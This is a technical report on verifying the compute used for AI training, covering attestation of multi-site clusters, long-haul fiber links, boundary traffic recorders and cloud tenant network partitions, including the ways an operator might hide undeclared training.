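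An evader using small pods would also need many copies of the model. At 30% of peak speed, a pod of 128 H100s would perform about 3.3 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4 would need about 1,500 such pods, but the experiments described here combined at most 20 copies. Nobody has shown that low-communication training works with close to 1,500 copies.

The limited memory of each pod offers less protection than it seems to. An evader would have to split a model that is too large for one pod, which adds traffic between pods. But *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi et al., 2026) studies how to compress this traffic as well, so that groups of machines on slow connections can each hold part of a model.

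Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so a treaty might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. For the same reason, negotiators would have to base pod limits on the best training methods available, leave room for better ones, and lower the limits when researchers find ways to train with less communication.

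## Can a long-haul optical link run by a carrier be attested?

To decide whether two campuses form one cluster, or to limit the traffic between them, a verifier needs evidence about the link between them. The routers at the two ends could provide some of this evidence by signing statements about themselves and the channel they share. But the fiber in between may belong to a telecom carrier, and many of the devices along it cannot add anything to the light they carry. Companies already sell several of the parts needed for attestation, but no deployed system uses them to attest links between AI sites for an outside party.

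### From one router to the other

Gradients leave the first campus through a router, which passes them to a transponder. The transponder converts the router's short-range signal into light at a precisely tuned wavelength, which can travel much farther. Some routers now do this themselves with plug-in modules, so a verifier has one fewer device to check. Cisco advertises a router for linking AI sites that supports 800-gigabit modules with a reach of up to 1,000 km, slightly less than the distance between the two hypothetical campuses.

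A multiplexer then combines the wavelengths from many transponders on one fiber. Amplifiers strengthen the light every 80 to 100 km, so a 1,100 km route has about a dozen. At junctions, optical switches can send individual wavelengths down different fibers. If the signal becomes too distorted, a regenerator converts it to electrical form and retransmits it. A second transponder and router receive the signal at the other campus.

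Transponders and regenerators process data, so manufacturers could build them to attest in much the same way as a router. Amplifiers and optical switches only handle light. ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025), a technical paper from the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm, explains that light at this level has no frame structure where such a device could write data. Network operators infer the state of a fiber by measuring the light and send management data separately. An amplifier with a security chip could therefore sign a report on its firmware and the optical power it measures, but it could not mark a stream of gradients to prove that the stream had passed through.

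Technicians and software can also connect a wavelength to the wrong place. To catch this, the management data can include a list of the signals engineers expect at each point. But the network operator supplies that list, so it guards against mistakes but offers little protection if the operator cheats.

### Who could sign for each part

Developers can get a link between campuses in four main ways.

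| Arrangement | What the AI operator controls | What the carrier controls | Who could sign evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned fiber | Everything | Nothing | The AI operator |
| Leased dark fiber | Routers, transponders and usually amplifiers | The cable and often the huts that house the amplifiers | The AI operator for the equipment; the carrier for the strands and their route |
| Leased wavelength | Routers | Transponders, amplifiers, optical switches and fiber | The AI operator for the routers; the carrier for capacity and route |
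| Managed service | Whatever it plugs into the carrier's ports | Everything between the ports, sometimes including routers | Mostly the carrier |

When one company owns the whole link, every signature about it comes from the prover's own equipment. A carrier gives the verifier a second source, which has less reason to lie. What the carrier can confirm depends on the contract. A carrier that leases out dark fiber, as in WhiteFiber's case, knows where the strands run but may not know how much data they carry, because the customer chooses the transponders.

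Carriers know more about the services they run themselves. In October 2026, the Korean carrier KT launched lines of 400 and 800 gigabits per second for AI data centers, with uses that include synchronizing GPU clusters, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. KT designs the route and equipment for each customer, so it could sign a statement about both. Two 800-gigabit lines at full capacity would be just enough to carry the 1,600 gigabits per second that the example campuses exchange on average.

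### What encryption shows

Operators often encrypt links between sites, and the encryption provides some evidence about the devices at each end. The usual method for Ethernet is MACsec. IEEE's *802.1AE* describes how two devices authenticate each other and one of them distributes the secret keys that protect each frame of data. Cisco sells a router with built-in MACsec and 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second for connecting AI clusters, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

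A working MACsec session shows each of the two devices that the other holds the right key. It is weaker evidence for anyone else, because both devices have the same session key and either could fabricate a recording of the traffic. A verifier would need an attested device at each end to sign a separate statement confirming that the session exists and naming its peer. Even then, the two devices could be in the same room, because holding a key doesn't prove where a device is.

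Optical equipment can also encrypt the data. ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) describes an optional scheme, FlexOsec, that encrypts and authenticates the data and authenticates some of the management information sent with it. Regenerators replace only their own small part of that information and pass the rest through unchanged. This gives the customer end-to-end protection, but the protected data contains no trace of the regenerators it passed through.

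IPsec works on internet packets and reveals the least about the link. Its endpoints can communicate over any route that carries internet traffic, including several carriers' networks in succession, so a valid session could be running over a private fiber, a leased wavelength or an ordinary internet connection.

All three methods make it harder for a verifier to inspect the traffic. MACsec's 2023 amendment also adds a way to disguise the size and timing of frames, which would make a tap on the cable less informative.

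### Attested routers and attested paths

A router can attest in much the same way as a GPU. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes a procedure for routers, switches and firewalls. In this procedure, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores the startup measurements and signs them for the verifier.

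This procedure shows which software and settings the router started with, but it doesn't cover continuous checks on a running router, or the router's location and connections. An administrator could start a router correctly and change its routes a minute later. *Attestation Event Stream Subscription* (Birkholz, Voit and Pan, 2026) proposes letting a verifier subscribe to a router's evidence instead of asking for it each time, which would make some later changes visible sooner.

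The closest proposal to a topology attestation for long links is Birkholz, Voit and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Path Routing*. It works as follows:

1. A router sends signed evidence to a verifier, which appraises it and returns a signed result.
2. A neighboring router sends the first one a fresh random number.
3. The first router replies with a "stamped passport", which combines the verifier's result with a new signed report containing that number.
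4. The neighbor checks the passport while the two routers set up their connection, and decides whether to add the link to a trusted topology.
5. The network sends sensitive traffic only over links in that topology.

If each router also signed a list of the links it had accepted, a verifier could assemble the lists into a map, but the map would have large gaps. The draft allows devices that carry only traffic they can't read to operate without attesting. That is sensible for the draft's purpose of keeping data confidential, but it means two routers can count as neighbors with a carrier's entire optical network between them.

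Another approach is to collect evidence from the packets. *Proof of Transit* (Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in which every router on a planned path holds part of a secret and uses it to update a value in each packet. The last router can then check that the packet visited all the others. But if the AI operator holds all the parts, it can compute every router's update on one machine, so the secrets would have to be locked inside attested devices.

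Engineers proposed combining attestation and proof of transit at two exploratory sessions of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. IETF (2025) minutes of the second session describe an important limit of the method, which can show that traffic passed through a node but not that it avoided other nodes. Participants were split on whether the problem was tractable (47 said yes and 52 no) and rejected the proposed charter by 57 to 34. The effort ended in May 2025 without a working group, according to IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)*. Individual engineers have kept working on related ideas, as Yang (2026) does in *SRv6 Path Verification*.

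The standards for encrypting links and attesting routers are therefore much further along than those for attesting paths:

| Technique | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| MACsec | Published; the 2018 edition is current, with a 2023 amendment and a revision in progress |
| FlexOsec | Published as an optional feature |
| IPsec | Published; the core specification dates from 2005 |
| Router attestation at startup | Published as guidance in December 2024 |
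| Requesting a router's evidence | Proposed Standard since December 2024 |
| Subscribing to a router's evidence | Draft, revised in June 2026 after a final call for comments |
| Trusted Path Routing | Individual draft, expired in January 2026 |
| Proof of Transit | Draft, last revised in 2020 and since expired; a security reviewer found "serious issues" |

The last version of Trusted Path Routing even contains an unfinished section called "My Section", whose only text is "foo".

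### What a delay measurement can prove

Light takes about 4.9 microseconds to travel 1 km in ordinary fiber, so a round trip takes about 0.8 milliseconds over WhiteFiber's 83 km and 10.8 milliseconds over the 1,100 km between the example campuses.

A verifier can reverse this calculation to get a device's maximum distance from its reply time. If the reply arrives T microseconds after the request was sent, the device is at most T ÷ (2 × 4.9) km away by ordinary fiber. For example, if a trusted clock at the first campus measures 10.8 milliseconds for a router's reply, the router is at most 1,100 km away. The reply time doesn't set a minimum distance, because the operator can add delay.

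Even the maximum distance depends on the type of fiber. In a talk summarized by Converge Digest, Microsoft's Yawei Yin named hollow-core fiber as a way to reduce latency. Light in this fiber travels through air or a vacuum at nearly full speed, taking about 3.3 microseconds per km. The same 10.8 milliseconds would allow about 1,600 km, so a verifier who can't rule out hollow-core fiber has to use that larger figure.

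The measurement also requires a fast reply. A TPM can take a tenth of a second to produce a signature, long enough for light to cross 20,000 km of fiber. Cryptographers keep this delay out of the measurement with distance bounding, in which the device replies immediately using a secret agreed beforehand and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. Someone would have to add this function to the routers or to separate devices at each end.

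A delay doesn't identify a route either. Suppose the campuses are 1,100 km apart in a straight line and the measured delay allows 1,150 km of fiber. A route that bends halfway could pass as far as √(575² − 550²) ≈ 168 km to one side of the straight line. A third data center anywhere in the area that 1,150 km of fiber can reach could lie on the route without making the delay suspicious. Real cables are usually longer than this because they follow roads, railways and river crossings, so the possible area is wider still.

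*Path Tracing* (Filsfils, 2026) proposes having each router add information to test packets, so the receiver can see which routers they crossed and the delay at each. This would narrow down the route considerably, but it would not reveal the optical devices between routers, and the verifier would have to trust the routers' clocks. The test packets might also take a different path from the gradients.

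### Evidence from the fiber and its owner

Reflectometry examines the fiber itself by sending a pulse of light down a strand and timing the faint light that scatters back. The resulting graph plots signal strength against distance, and joints, sharp bends and breaks show up as steps or spikes. Because the joints are at irregular distances, the graph can serve as a fingerprint. An inspector could record it once and check later that the strand was still the same.

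On a long link, the pulse usually stops at the first amplifier, which blocks light traveling backwards. The inspectors would need to measure at about a dozen sites along an 1,100 km route, or rely on the carrier's instruments. They could also miss a small tap. A splitter that diverts half of the light causes an obvious loss of 3 decibels, but one that diverts 1% causes only 0.04 decibels, about the same as an ordinary splice. The graph also doesn't show how many wavelengths a strand carries or how much data is on them.

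Carriers have route maps, splicing plans, fault reports and invoices that could fill some of these gaps. They keep these records for repairs and billing, so many will predate any dispute with a verifier. A wavelength contract also states a capacity, which an inspector can't learn by looking at a cable. But the records cover only the carrier's own network. A circuit may end in a building where many networks meet, and the AI operator can buy the last few kilometers from another company.

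### Reroutes, upgrades and borders

A verifier would have to update its evidence often. Yin said that long-haul fiber falls far short of the "five nines" that cloud services often aim for (99.999% availability, or about five minutes of failure a year). Carriers therefore build backup paths. If a fault moved the example link to a route of 1,400 km, the round trip would rise from 10.8 to 13.7 milliseconds. The verifier would need the carrier's fault reports to distinguish such a reroute from a deliberate change. Without them, it would raise many false alarms if it treated every jump as a violation, and it could miss a deliberate change if it ignored the jumps.

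Backup paths also make a link's capacity harder to determine. Some systems send the same data over both paths, so the second adds reliability but no capacity. If the customer could instead send different data over each path, a service sold as 800 gigabits per second could carry 1,600, enough for the average traffic between the example campuses. KT offers dual paths but has not disclosed how it switches between them.

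Operators can raise a link's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends, without laying new fiber. WhiteFiber's link gained 25 terabits per second between its July test and its October launch. That increase is more than 15 times the traffic between the example campuses. A signed statement of capacity can therefore go out of date within weeks.

A verifier could measure capacity by sending random data from one end and checking how fast it arrives at the other. If 16 terabits arrive in 10 seconds, the link can carry at least 1.6 terabits per second. Its true capacity might be far higher, because the operator can slow the test down or leave some wavelengths switched off. The test is therefore useful to an operator that wants to prove it has a fast link, but much less useful for enforcing a limit on capacity.

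Attesting a link is harder when it crosses national borders, because the verifier may lack authority over foreign carriers. One use case at the IETF sessions concerned Swiss banking rules. The shortest network path between Sion and Geneva runs through France, and a customer may need proof that its data took the longer route within Switzerland. The proposal was initially limited to a network under one operator's control. An international link may involve several carriers, and each could sign only for its own part. A foreign carrier may have no duty to answer the verifier, or its country's law may forbid it to. Under a treaty between rivals, a verifier might also have little trust in a carrier that the other government owns or can pressure.

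### One link or every link

The evidence for the example link could be fairly strong if the wavelengths are leased and the carrier cooperates. The two routers would attest their software and identify each other as MACsec peers. The carrier would sign a description of the circuit, and a data test would confirm a minimum speed. If inspectors had also seen both routers in place, a verifier could reasonably accept that the campuses have a link of at least that speed.

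Attesting this link would not show that it is the only one between the campuses. Another carrier's cable could connect them through a router that nobody has attested, and every signature about the first link would still be valid. Asking the first carrier for more records wouldn't help, since it has no reason to know about a competitor's cable.

Link evidence can still expose a false claim that the operator has declared every link. An attested router might report an undeclared active port, or a carrier's invoices might list a second circuit. But if the verifier finds no such discrepancy, it has learned only about the routers and carriers it checked. To rule out other links, it would have to examine the campuses and find every cable that leaves them.

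## Does topology attestation hold up across several sites?

When a verifier combines evidence from several sites, claims about membership and internal wiring hold up fairly well. Establishing what all the sites looked like at one moment is harder, and showing that no other site belongs to the cluster is harder still. Recording everything that crosses a site's boundary avoids part of that last problem. But two campuses that combine gradients at every step send far more data across their boundaries than a chatbot service does, and the main proposal for recording boundary traffic focuses on chatbots.

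### Joining the evidence

Suppose a verifier wants a single map of the two example campuses. Nobody appears to have built a system that would produce one, but many of the parts exist. The speaker in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. A joint attestation could build on this:

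1. The verifier sends both campuses the same fresh random number and sets a deadline for replies.
2. At each campus, every accelerator, network card and switch signs a report that contains the number. The network cards and switches also list the neighbor on each of their ports.
3. A collecting machine at each campus bundles these reports, like the main slot of a composite router.
4. The border routers at the two ends of the fiber sign statements about the link, and each names the other's key.
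5. The verifier checks the signatures and merges the two bundles into one graph. It draws a line between the campuses only if the routers' statements match.
6. It then looks for active ports that lead to nothing on the map.

The last step is a useful check because every link uses two ports. If the devices report 1,010 active ports and the verifier can draw only 500 links, ten ports lead somewhere else. Some will be ordinary internet connections, but the operator has to account for all ten.

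The campuses' maps can be merged only if they describe devices in the same terms. Both campuses may have a server called "rack 12, slot 4", so the merged map has to identify devices by their cryptographic keys. A key that appears at both campuses should be counted only once, and it suggests that someone has copied the key or is relaying answers from one campus to the other.

The routers at either end of a link also need a common name for it. One might label its port with the city the link leads to, while the other uses the carrier's circuit number. If several parallel links connect the same two routers, the verifier could easily pair the wrong ends. The routers can prevent this by sending a random value over each link and signing it at both ends.

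Software versions will often differ, because operators upgrade large fleets in stages. A rule requiring identical versions would make part of the cluster fail attestation during every upgrade. A dated list of acceptable versions would be more practical, provided that both campuses use the same list.

The campuses also have to take their measurements at about the same time, which is the hardest of these conditions to meet.

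### What survives

Attestation of which chips belong to the cluster holds up well across sites. A chip's signature is just as valid when the rest of the cluster is 1,100 km away, and two lists of 60,000 distinct keys can be combined into one list of 120,000. As with a single site, the verifier still needs inspectors or timing measurements to tell where each chip is. Attestation of each campus's internal wiring also holds up, because each campus can document its own links without help from the other, and a mistake at one doesn't affect the other's half of the map.

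Timing is more of a problem. A five-minute deadline for replies gives an operator five minutes to change something. Nobody can move a chip between the campuses that quickly, but an optical circuit switch could connect a fiber to the second campus while the routers report and to a third campus afterwards.

More frequent checks make it harder for the operator to divert a link between them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests "liveness pings", cryptographic challenges that important hardware has to answer every few seconds. Even occasional checks help if the operator can't predict them. If the operator diverts a link for a fraction f of the time, k checks at random moments catch this at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. If f is 10%, 30 checks have about a 96% chance of catching it.

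A missing reply is harder to interpret, because chips also break. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from the training of Meta's Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the two campuses would have a failure every 25 minutes, and a verifier that treated each missing reply as a violation would raise nearly 60 false alarms a day. Harack and colleagues accept that a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering. The attestation would need an allowance for chips under repair, and an evader could use that allowance to hide a few chips.

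Even a perfectly timed map shows only which devices are connected, not which are working together, and the devices working together can change within the hour. If one campus uses NVIDIA's GPUs and the other Google's TPUs, the verifier also has to rely on two manufacturers' keys and reference values, and the two kinds of chips' reports may not cover the same things. Older chips may be unable to attest at all. The verifier could still include them based on an inspector's count, but it should mark that part of the map as weaker evidence.

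If the sites have different operators, nobody may be able to vouch for the whole cluster. Two companies could each send a network map to the verifier without showing it to the other, and they would have to agree only about the links between them. But neither could truthfully state that the two maps cover the entire cluster, because the other might have a third partner. Covenant-72B's participants could come and go between rounds, so the verifier would have needed a new list of them about every 20 minutes.

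### The site that signs nothing

Completeness is already difficult at one site, and each additional site adds more outside connections to check. Suppose a third, undeclared campus joins the training run through the front-end network of one of two declared campuses. With the Covenant-72B settings, a single server's front-end card could easily carry the traffic, and the declared campuses' reports would look the same as before. The port check would show some outside connections, as it would at any data center.

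Baker and colleagues divide this into two problems, accounting for how known data centers are used and ruling out hidden ones. A joint map helps with known data centers. For hidden ones, they suggest following random samples of AI chips from the factory to the end of their lives, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number. This would be difficult for chips that companies have already sold, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

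Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, verifying a claim that two campuses are the whole cluster depends less on evidence from the campuses than on an inventory of the chips everywhere else.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

A verifier can rely less on that inventory by monitoring the boundary of each known site. It then only has to make sure that every cable leaving the site passes through a recorder. Any outside machine working with the chips inside must send data past the recorder, wherever that machine is and whether or not anyone has declared it.

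The most detailed design is the Secure Gateway Device of Cankaya and colleagues. The operator puts these devices on every link between the data center and the outside world, normally at a point where the traffic is not encrypted. They handle outgoing data as follows:

1. A filter overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, since these could carry a hidden message. The new values come from random numbers that the prover and verifier generate together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.
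2. The filter holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message.
3. A processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends it to the verifier. Nothing else goes to the verifier.
4. The prover stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the hash and repeats the computation that supposedly produced it, without showing the data to the verifier.

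Neither the prover nor the verifier has to trust the other's chips. A passive splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier's hash processor sends, and the prover can calculate the same hashes from its own data to check that the processor isn't secretly sending anything else. The prover also controls a device that re-times the hashes to remove any signal in their timing, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device didn't change them. Both sides can inspect the splitters, which are little more than fused glass fiber.

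The verifier needs to check only a small sample of records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of hitting at least one of them. The number of challenges needed doesn't grow with the amount of traffic, but the prover has to keep all the data because it can't predict which records the verifier will choose.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 GPUs would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. They assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. Storing a year of this data on 28-terabyte hard drives at about €500 each would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Packing several tokens into each message and compressing the data would make storage much cheaper.

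The design is for inference traffic, the requests and answers that pass between a model and its users. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that the design, like all taps, works only if it intercepts all or nearly all communication, so it depends on physical monitoring of the site.

Some leaks are too slow to matter for joint training. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* considers keeping hidden radio and power-line signals below a few kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit per second, one exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take about seven years, even with Covenant-72B's compression.

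The model's own answers can leak more data. Small rounding differences make it hard to repeat a computation exactly, and a cheating prover could use those differences to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 60,000 GPUs at full output, this comes to 12 megabits per second, so one of those compressed exchanges would take about five hours. The GPUs would also have little time to train, because they would be busy generating the text that hides the gradients.

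All of this is still at the proposal stage. Cankaya and colleagues cite existing versions of the main components, but nobody has tested the complete device. A related design, the Glass Perimeter, is also at an early stage, according to *If you can't trust then verify*.

### Taps inside, fences outside

Baker and colleagues would also place taps inside the cluster, between racks, servers or even individual chips, to log random samples of the data itself. This could reveal undeclared training even if its results never left the building. But a single tap could fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, and tapping individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the system. If the traffic is encrypted, the prover also has to share keys. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such logs that a cluster ran only the declared program.

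The "digital perimeter" of Harack and colleagues is a broader idea. It is any boundary that data cannot cross without being noticed, and they describe four ways to build one:

- an air gap, with no remote connections at all;
- hardware that records cryptographic commitments to all traffic, much like the Secure Gateway Device;
- gateways that encrypt everything leaving the site with keys from both the prover and the verifier, so that neither can read it alone;
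- recording and encryption together.

They also suggest putting one perimeter inside another, with a gateway for each pod and another for the whole data center, so that anyone smuggling data out would have to defeat both. But they warn that even a verifier who could inspect everything at the boundary would not know its full meaning, because the prover could hide information in data that looks like noise.

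An air gap rules out joint training over a fiber link. The other three could allow such training, but they would have to handle its traffic.

### What gradients do to a boundary

Cankaya says a boundary for inference could enclose a single pod of a few hundred accelerators. Training would need either a boundary around the whole cluster in use or taps that can handle very fast links. The prover and verifier would negotiate the boundary's size, so they would decide where a cluster ends rather than discover it.

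If each of the two example campuses has its own fence, every gradient has to cross both fences. The table shows how much data this would add, using the same drives and prices as before. The last row gives the text output of 60,000 GPUs for comparison.

| Traffic leaving one campus | Average rate | Data per day | Storage for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients, every step | 1.6 Tb/s | 17 PB | 62,000 drives, €31 million |
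| 16-bit results, every 100 steps | 16 Gb/s | 170 TB | 620 drives, €310,000 |
| Covenant-72B settings | 0.73 Gb/s | 7.9 TB | 28 drives, €14,000 |
| Chatbot answers, one token per message | 192 Gb/s | 2.1 PB | 7,400 drives, €3.7 million |

The same amounts of training data arrive from the other campus, but storing one copy of each transfer is enough if the records at both ends match.

Synchronous training produces about eight times as much data as the chatbot, which is burdensome but feasible to store. At $30,000 per H100, a price Baker and colleagues use, each campus has about $1.8 billion worth of GPUs, so 100 days of storage would cost around 2% of that. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification that costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

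Hashing should also be manageable. Cankaya and colleagues cite a design that hashes 34 gigabits per second on a small part of a programmable chip. About 47 copies could hash 1.6 terabits per second and would in theory fit on half of one chip that costs around $4,000. Holding packets for up to 100 milliseconds at each gateway would add at most 2% to a 10-second step if the campuses had to wait for the delayed packets. The same delay would ruin performance on the networks inside a campus.

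Checking the data is harder than storing it. The secure facility can repeat the calculation behind one campus's gradient only if it has the model's parameters at that step, and those depend on every gradient the other campus has sent. Replaying training is also technically harder than replaying a chatbot's answers.

Training methods that communicate less often nearly eliminate the storage problem. With the Covenant-72B settings, the campuses would send less than 1% as much data as the chatbot does. But the verifier could then no longer detect training from traffic volume and would have to rely on its random challenges.

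### A fence for each campus

A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the proposal would require a ban on training across data centers. As an alternative, the commenter suggested monitoring every participating site and requiring each hash that leaves one site to match a hash that arrives at another.

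In reply, the author called this a "tricky edge case" because the traffic is so heavy and the links are hard to secure. He or she proposed treating each cluster as an island and recording random samples from the fibers, without telling the prover which fiber the verifier would sample or when. The author also expected very large clusters to make pre-training across data centers unnecessary. That may be right for some developers, but Google has already trained models across several data centers, and Microsoft has built a network for this purpose.

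Comparing hashes would work only if the gateways at both ends divided the traffic into the same groups, and lost packets could cause false alarms. If it worked, the verifier could confirm that each campus had received what the other sent without seeing any of the data. That would be especially useful if the campuses belonged to different companies.

Matching hashes would not rule out a hidden campus, though. The operator could put a splitter on the long fiber and copy the gradients to a third site, and the hashes at both ends would still agree. The third site could then follow the training, but it could contribute only by sending its own results to one of the declared campuses.

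If those results came in through the recorded links, the operator would have to pass them off as something else, such as training data or users' files. Cankaya and colleagues do not try to limit hidden messages in incoming data, because people can send almost anything to a model. The verifier would have to catch the results by challenging a record that contains them, which becomes less likely as honest traffic grows. At 0.73 gigabits per second, the third site's results would be only about 0.05% of the incoming data if the declared campuses were exchanging 1.6 terabits per second. The 3,200 challenges would then hit one of its records 77% of the time instead of 96%. If the declared campuses exchanged only 16 gigabits per second, the share would rise to over 4%, and 100 challenges would hit one 99% of the time. In either case, the secure facility would still have to detect that the operator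 had mislabeled the record.

### A fence around both

If a single boundary encloses both campuses, the gradients never leave it, so nobody has to record 17 petabytes a day. But the boundary then also encloses 1,100 km of fiber and about a dozen amplifier huts, which are hardly practical to guard.

Encryption might replace the guards. The gateways that Harack and colleagues propose for a data center's edge could be adapted to encrypt traffic between the campuses with keys from both the prover and the verifier. Without the keys, a third site that copied the light could not read the traffic or insert its own gradients. However, both sides would have to trust the gateways, a requirement that the Secure Gateway Device avoids. If somebody compromised a gateway, the verifier would have no record of the gradient traffic to challenge later. Recording the encrypted traffic as well would provide one,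 but would bring back the need for storage.

A joint boundary is also more likely to fail as the number of sites grows, because a leak at any one site makes the claim about the whole boundary false. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of an undetected leak. The chance of at least one leak is about 4% for two sites, but 37% for the 23 sites in Epoch AI's calculation. If each site had its own boundary, a leak at one would still leave the records from the other 22 as good evidence about those sites.

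Separate boundaries are also easier to keep when a site's work changes. If the second campus leaves the training run and starts serving a chatbot, its records remain as useful as before, though they cover a different type of traffic. With a joint boundary, the operator would have to include the chatbot's traffic or redraw the boundary. A joint boundary therefore makes most sense for campuses that will work on one model for months, while separate ones suit companies like Microsoft that expect to reassign their sites from week to week.

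## Can a cloud tenant's network partition be the attested boundary?

A campus boundary is a poor fit for a cloud, where many customers share the same buildings and network. Suppose a cloud company owns one of the example campuses. One customer rents 24,000 of its 60,000 H100s for training, and hundreds of others share the rest. That customer also rents 12,000 GPUs in each of two other regions. An attestation of the campus would cover hundreds of unrelated jobs and miss half of that customer's GPUs.

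Cloud companies already separate their customers, or tenants, by dividing networks into partitions. Machines in a partition can exchange data with each other but not with other machines on the same switches. A partition matches a customer's machines more closely than a building's walls do, but it is defined by settings, which can change without any rewiring.

### How a cloud separates its tenants

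NVIDIA sells cloud providers much of the equipment involved and also publishes Infra Controller (NICo), software for renting out whole servers. NICo creates separate partitions on InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*. Other clouds use different software, so some of the details below may not apply to them.

On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager configures every network card and switch. It gives each port a table of partition keys, and every ordinary packet must carry one. The key is a 16-bit number, with 15 bits for the partition and one for the membership type. If a packet's key matches nothing in the receiving card's table, the card discards the packet. The switch next to a server can make the same check if the operator has turned this on.

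NVIDIA explains that a tenant's software can use only the partition keys already in its network card's table. Changing the table requires a separate management key, which the subnet manager holds. The cloud company can also make the card's firmware block management packets from the server, so even a tenant with full control of the server can't impersonate the subnet manager. But partition keys only control which machines belong to a partition. They don't encrypt anything, and whoever runs the subnet manager can add another machine.

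Tenants still have some control. In NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, the tenant creates a partition and chooses which of its own servers join it. NICo then selects a partition key from a range the operator has reserved and sends the subnet manager's software a request to apply it.

On Ethernet, the tenant creates a virtual private cloud (VPC). The DPU in each server keeps a separate routing table for every VPC the server belongs to. The tenant can run any software on the server, but the cloud company controls the DPU, which carries no tenant traffic until NICo assigns the server to a VPC. This boundary has more openings than the InfiniBand one, because a server can belong to several VPCs and a tenant can join two VPCs by "peering" them. A verifier would have to follow these connections to find out how far the partition reaches, as with the "transitively connected" machines in the executive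 order.

In an NVLink rack, control software on one of the switches assigns each GPU to a single partition. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows an administrator splitting a 72-GPU rack into two partitions of 36. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes eight-GPU servers that host virtual machines, where the virtualization software activates partitions through a program called Fabric Manager.

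An NVLink partition can't extend beyond one NVLink domain, which is usually a rack. But NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* lets tenants create "logical partitions" that include GPUs in several racks, even though GPUs in different racks can't share memory. A certificate that gave only the logical partition's name would therefore suggest NVLink connections that don't exist.

| Network | Who configures the partition | Where the setting is stored | What could sign it |
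|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | The tenant chooses members; the cloud company runs the subnet manager | Key tables in network cards and switches, and the manager's own records | The network card or the switch |
| Ethernet | The tenant creates VPCs; the cloud company controls the DPUs | Routing tables on each DPU | The DPU |
| NVLink | The tenant assigns GPUs; the cloud company runs the control software | The control software on a switch in the rack | The switch; the GPU could confirm its own partition number |

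### What the devices sign now

The last column describes what manufacturers could build. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists everything that a ConnectX-8 network card signs, including hashes of its firmware and configuration, version numbers and whether debugging is enabled. The list does not include partition keys. NVIDIA says the signed evidence from the security chip in an NVLink switch tray covers startup firmware, drivers and security settings.

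A verifier can therefore learn that a card is genuine and runs firmware that enforces partitions, but not which partition the card is in. Adding that information looks like a fairly small change, because the key table is already in the card's hardware and the firmware could sign a copy of it along with the verifier's random number.

Confidential-computing products focus on groups of GPUs within a server. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed an eight-GPU mode for Hopper and a single-GPU mode for the newer Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now describes Blackwell servers that protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, and a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that someone with physical access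 could expose it.

Performance is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for inference. In NVIDIA's tests on an eight-GPU Blackwell server, confidential computing reduced a 397-billion-parameter model's output by 1% to 7.5%. Those tests didn't include training.

Attesting a whole rack as one system was still a challenge in June 2026. That month, GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* named 11 cloud providers that were adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. But Nertney and Gilson reported that different companies implement attestation inconsistently and that the standards for attestation policies have gaps.

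Cloud and chip companies run verification services too. Google Cloud accepts reports from both GPUs and NVLink switches. Intel can check a CPU and a GPU together, but it usually sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and copies NVIDIA's verdict into the result, so Intel's signature doesn't add an independent check of the GPU.

The customer in the example has 24,000 H100s in 3,000 servers on this campus. Today's products could attest each server separately, which would give the verifier 3,000 good certificates but no signed evidence that the servers share a partition. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined how an individual GPU proves its identity and firmware, but nobody appears to have published a comparable independent study of whether network partitions hold against a dishonest operator.

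### What a signed partition would prove

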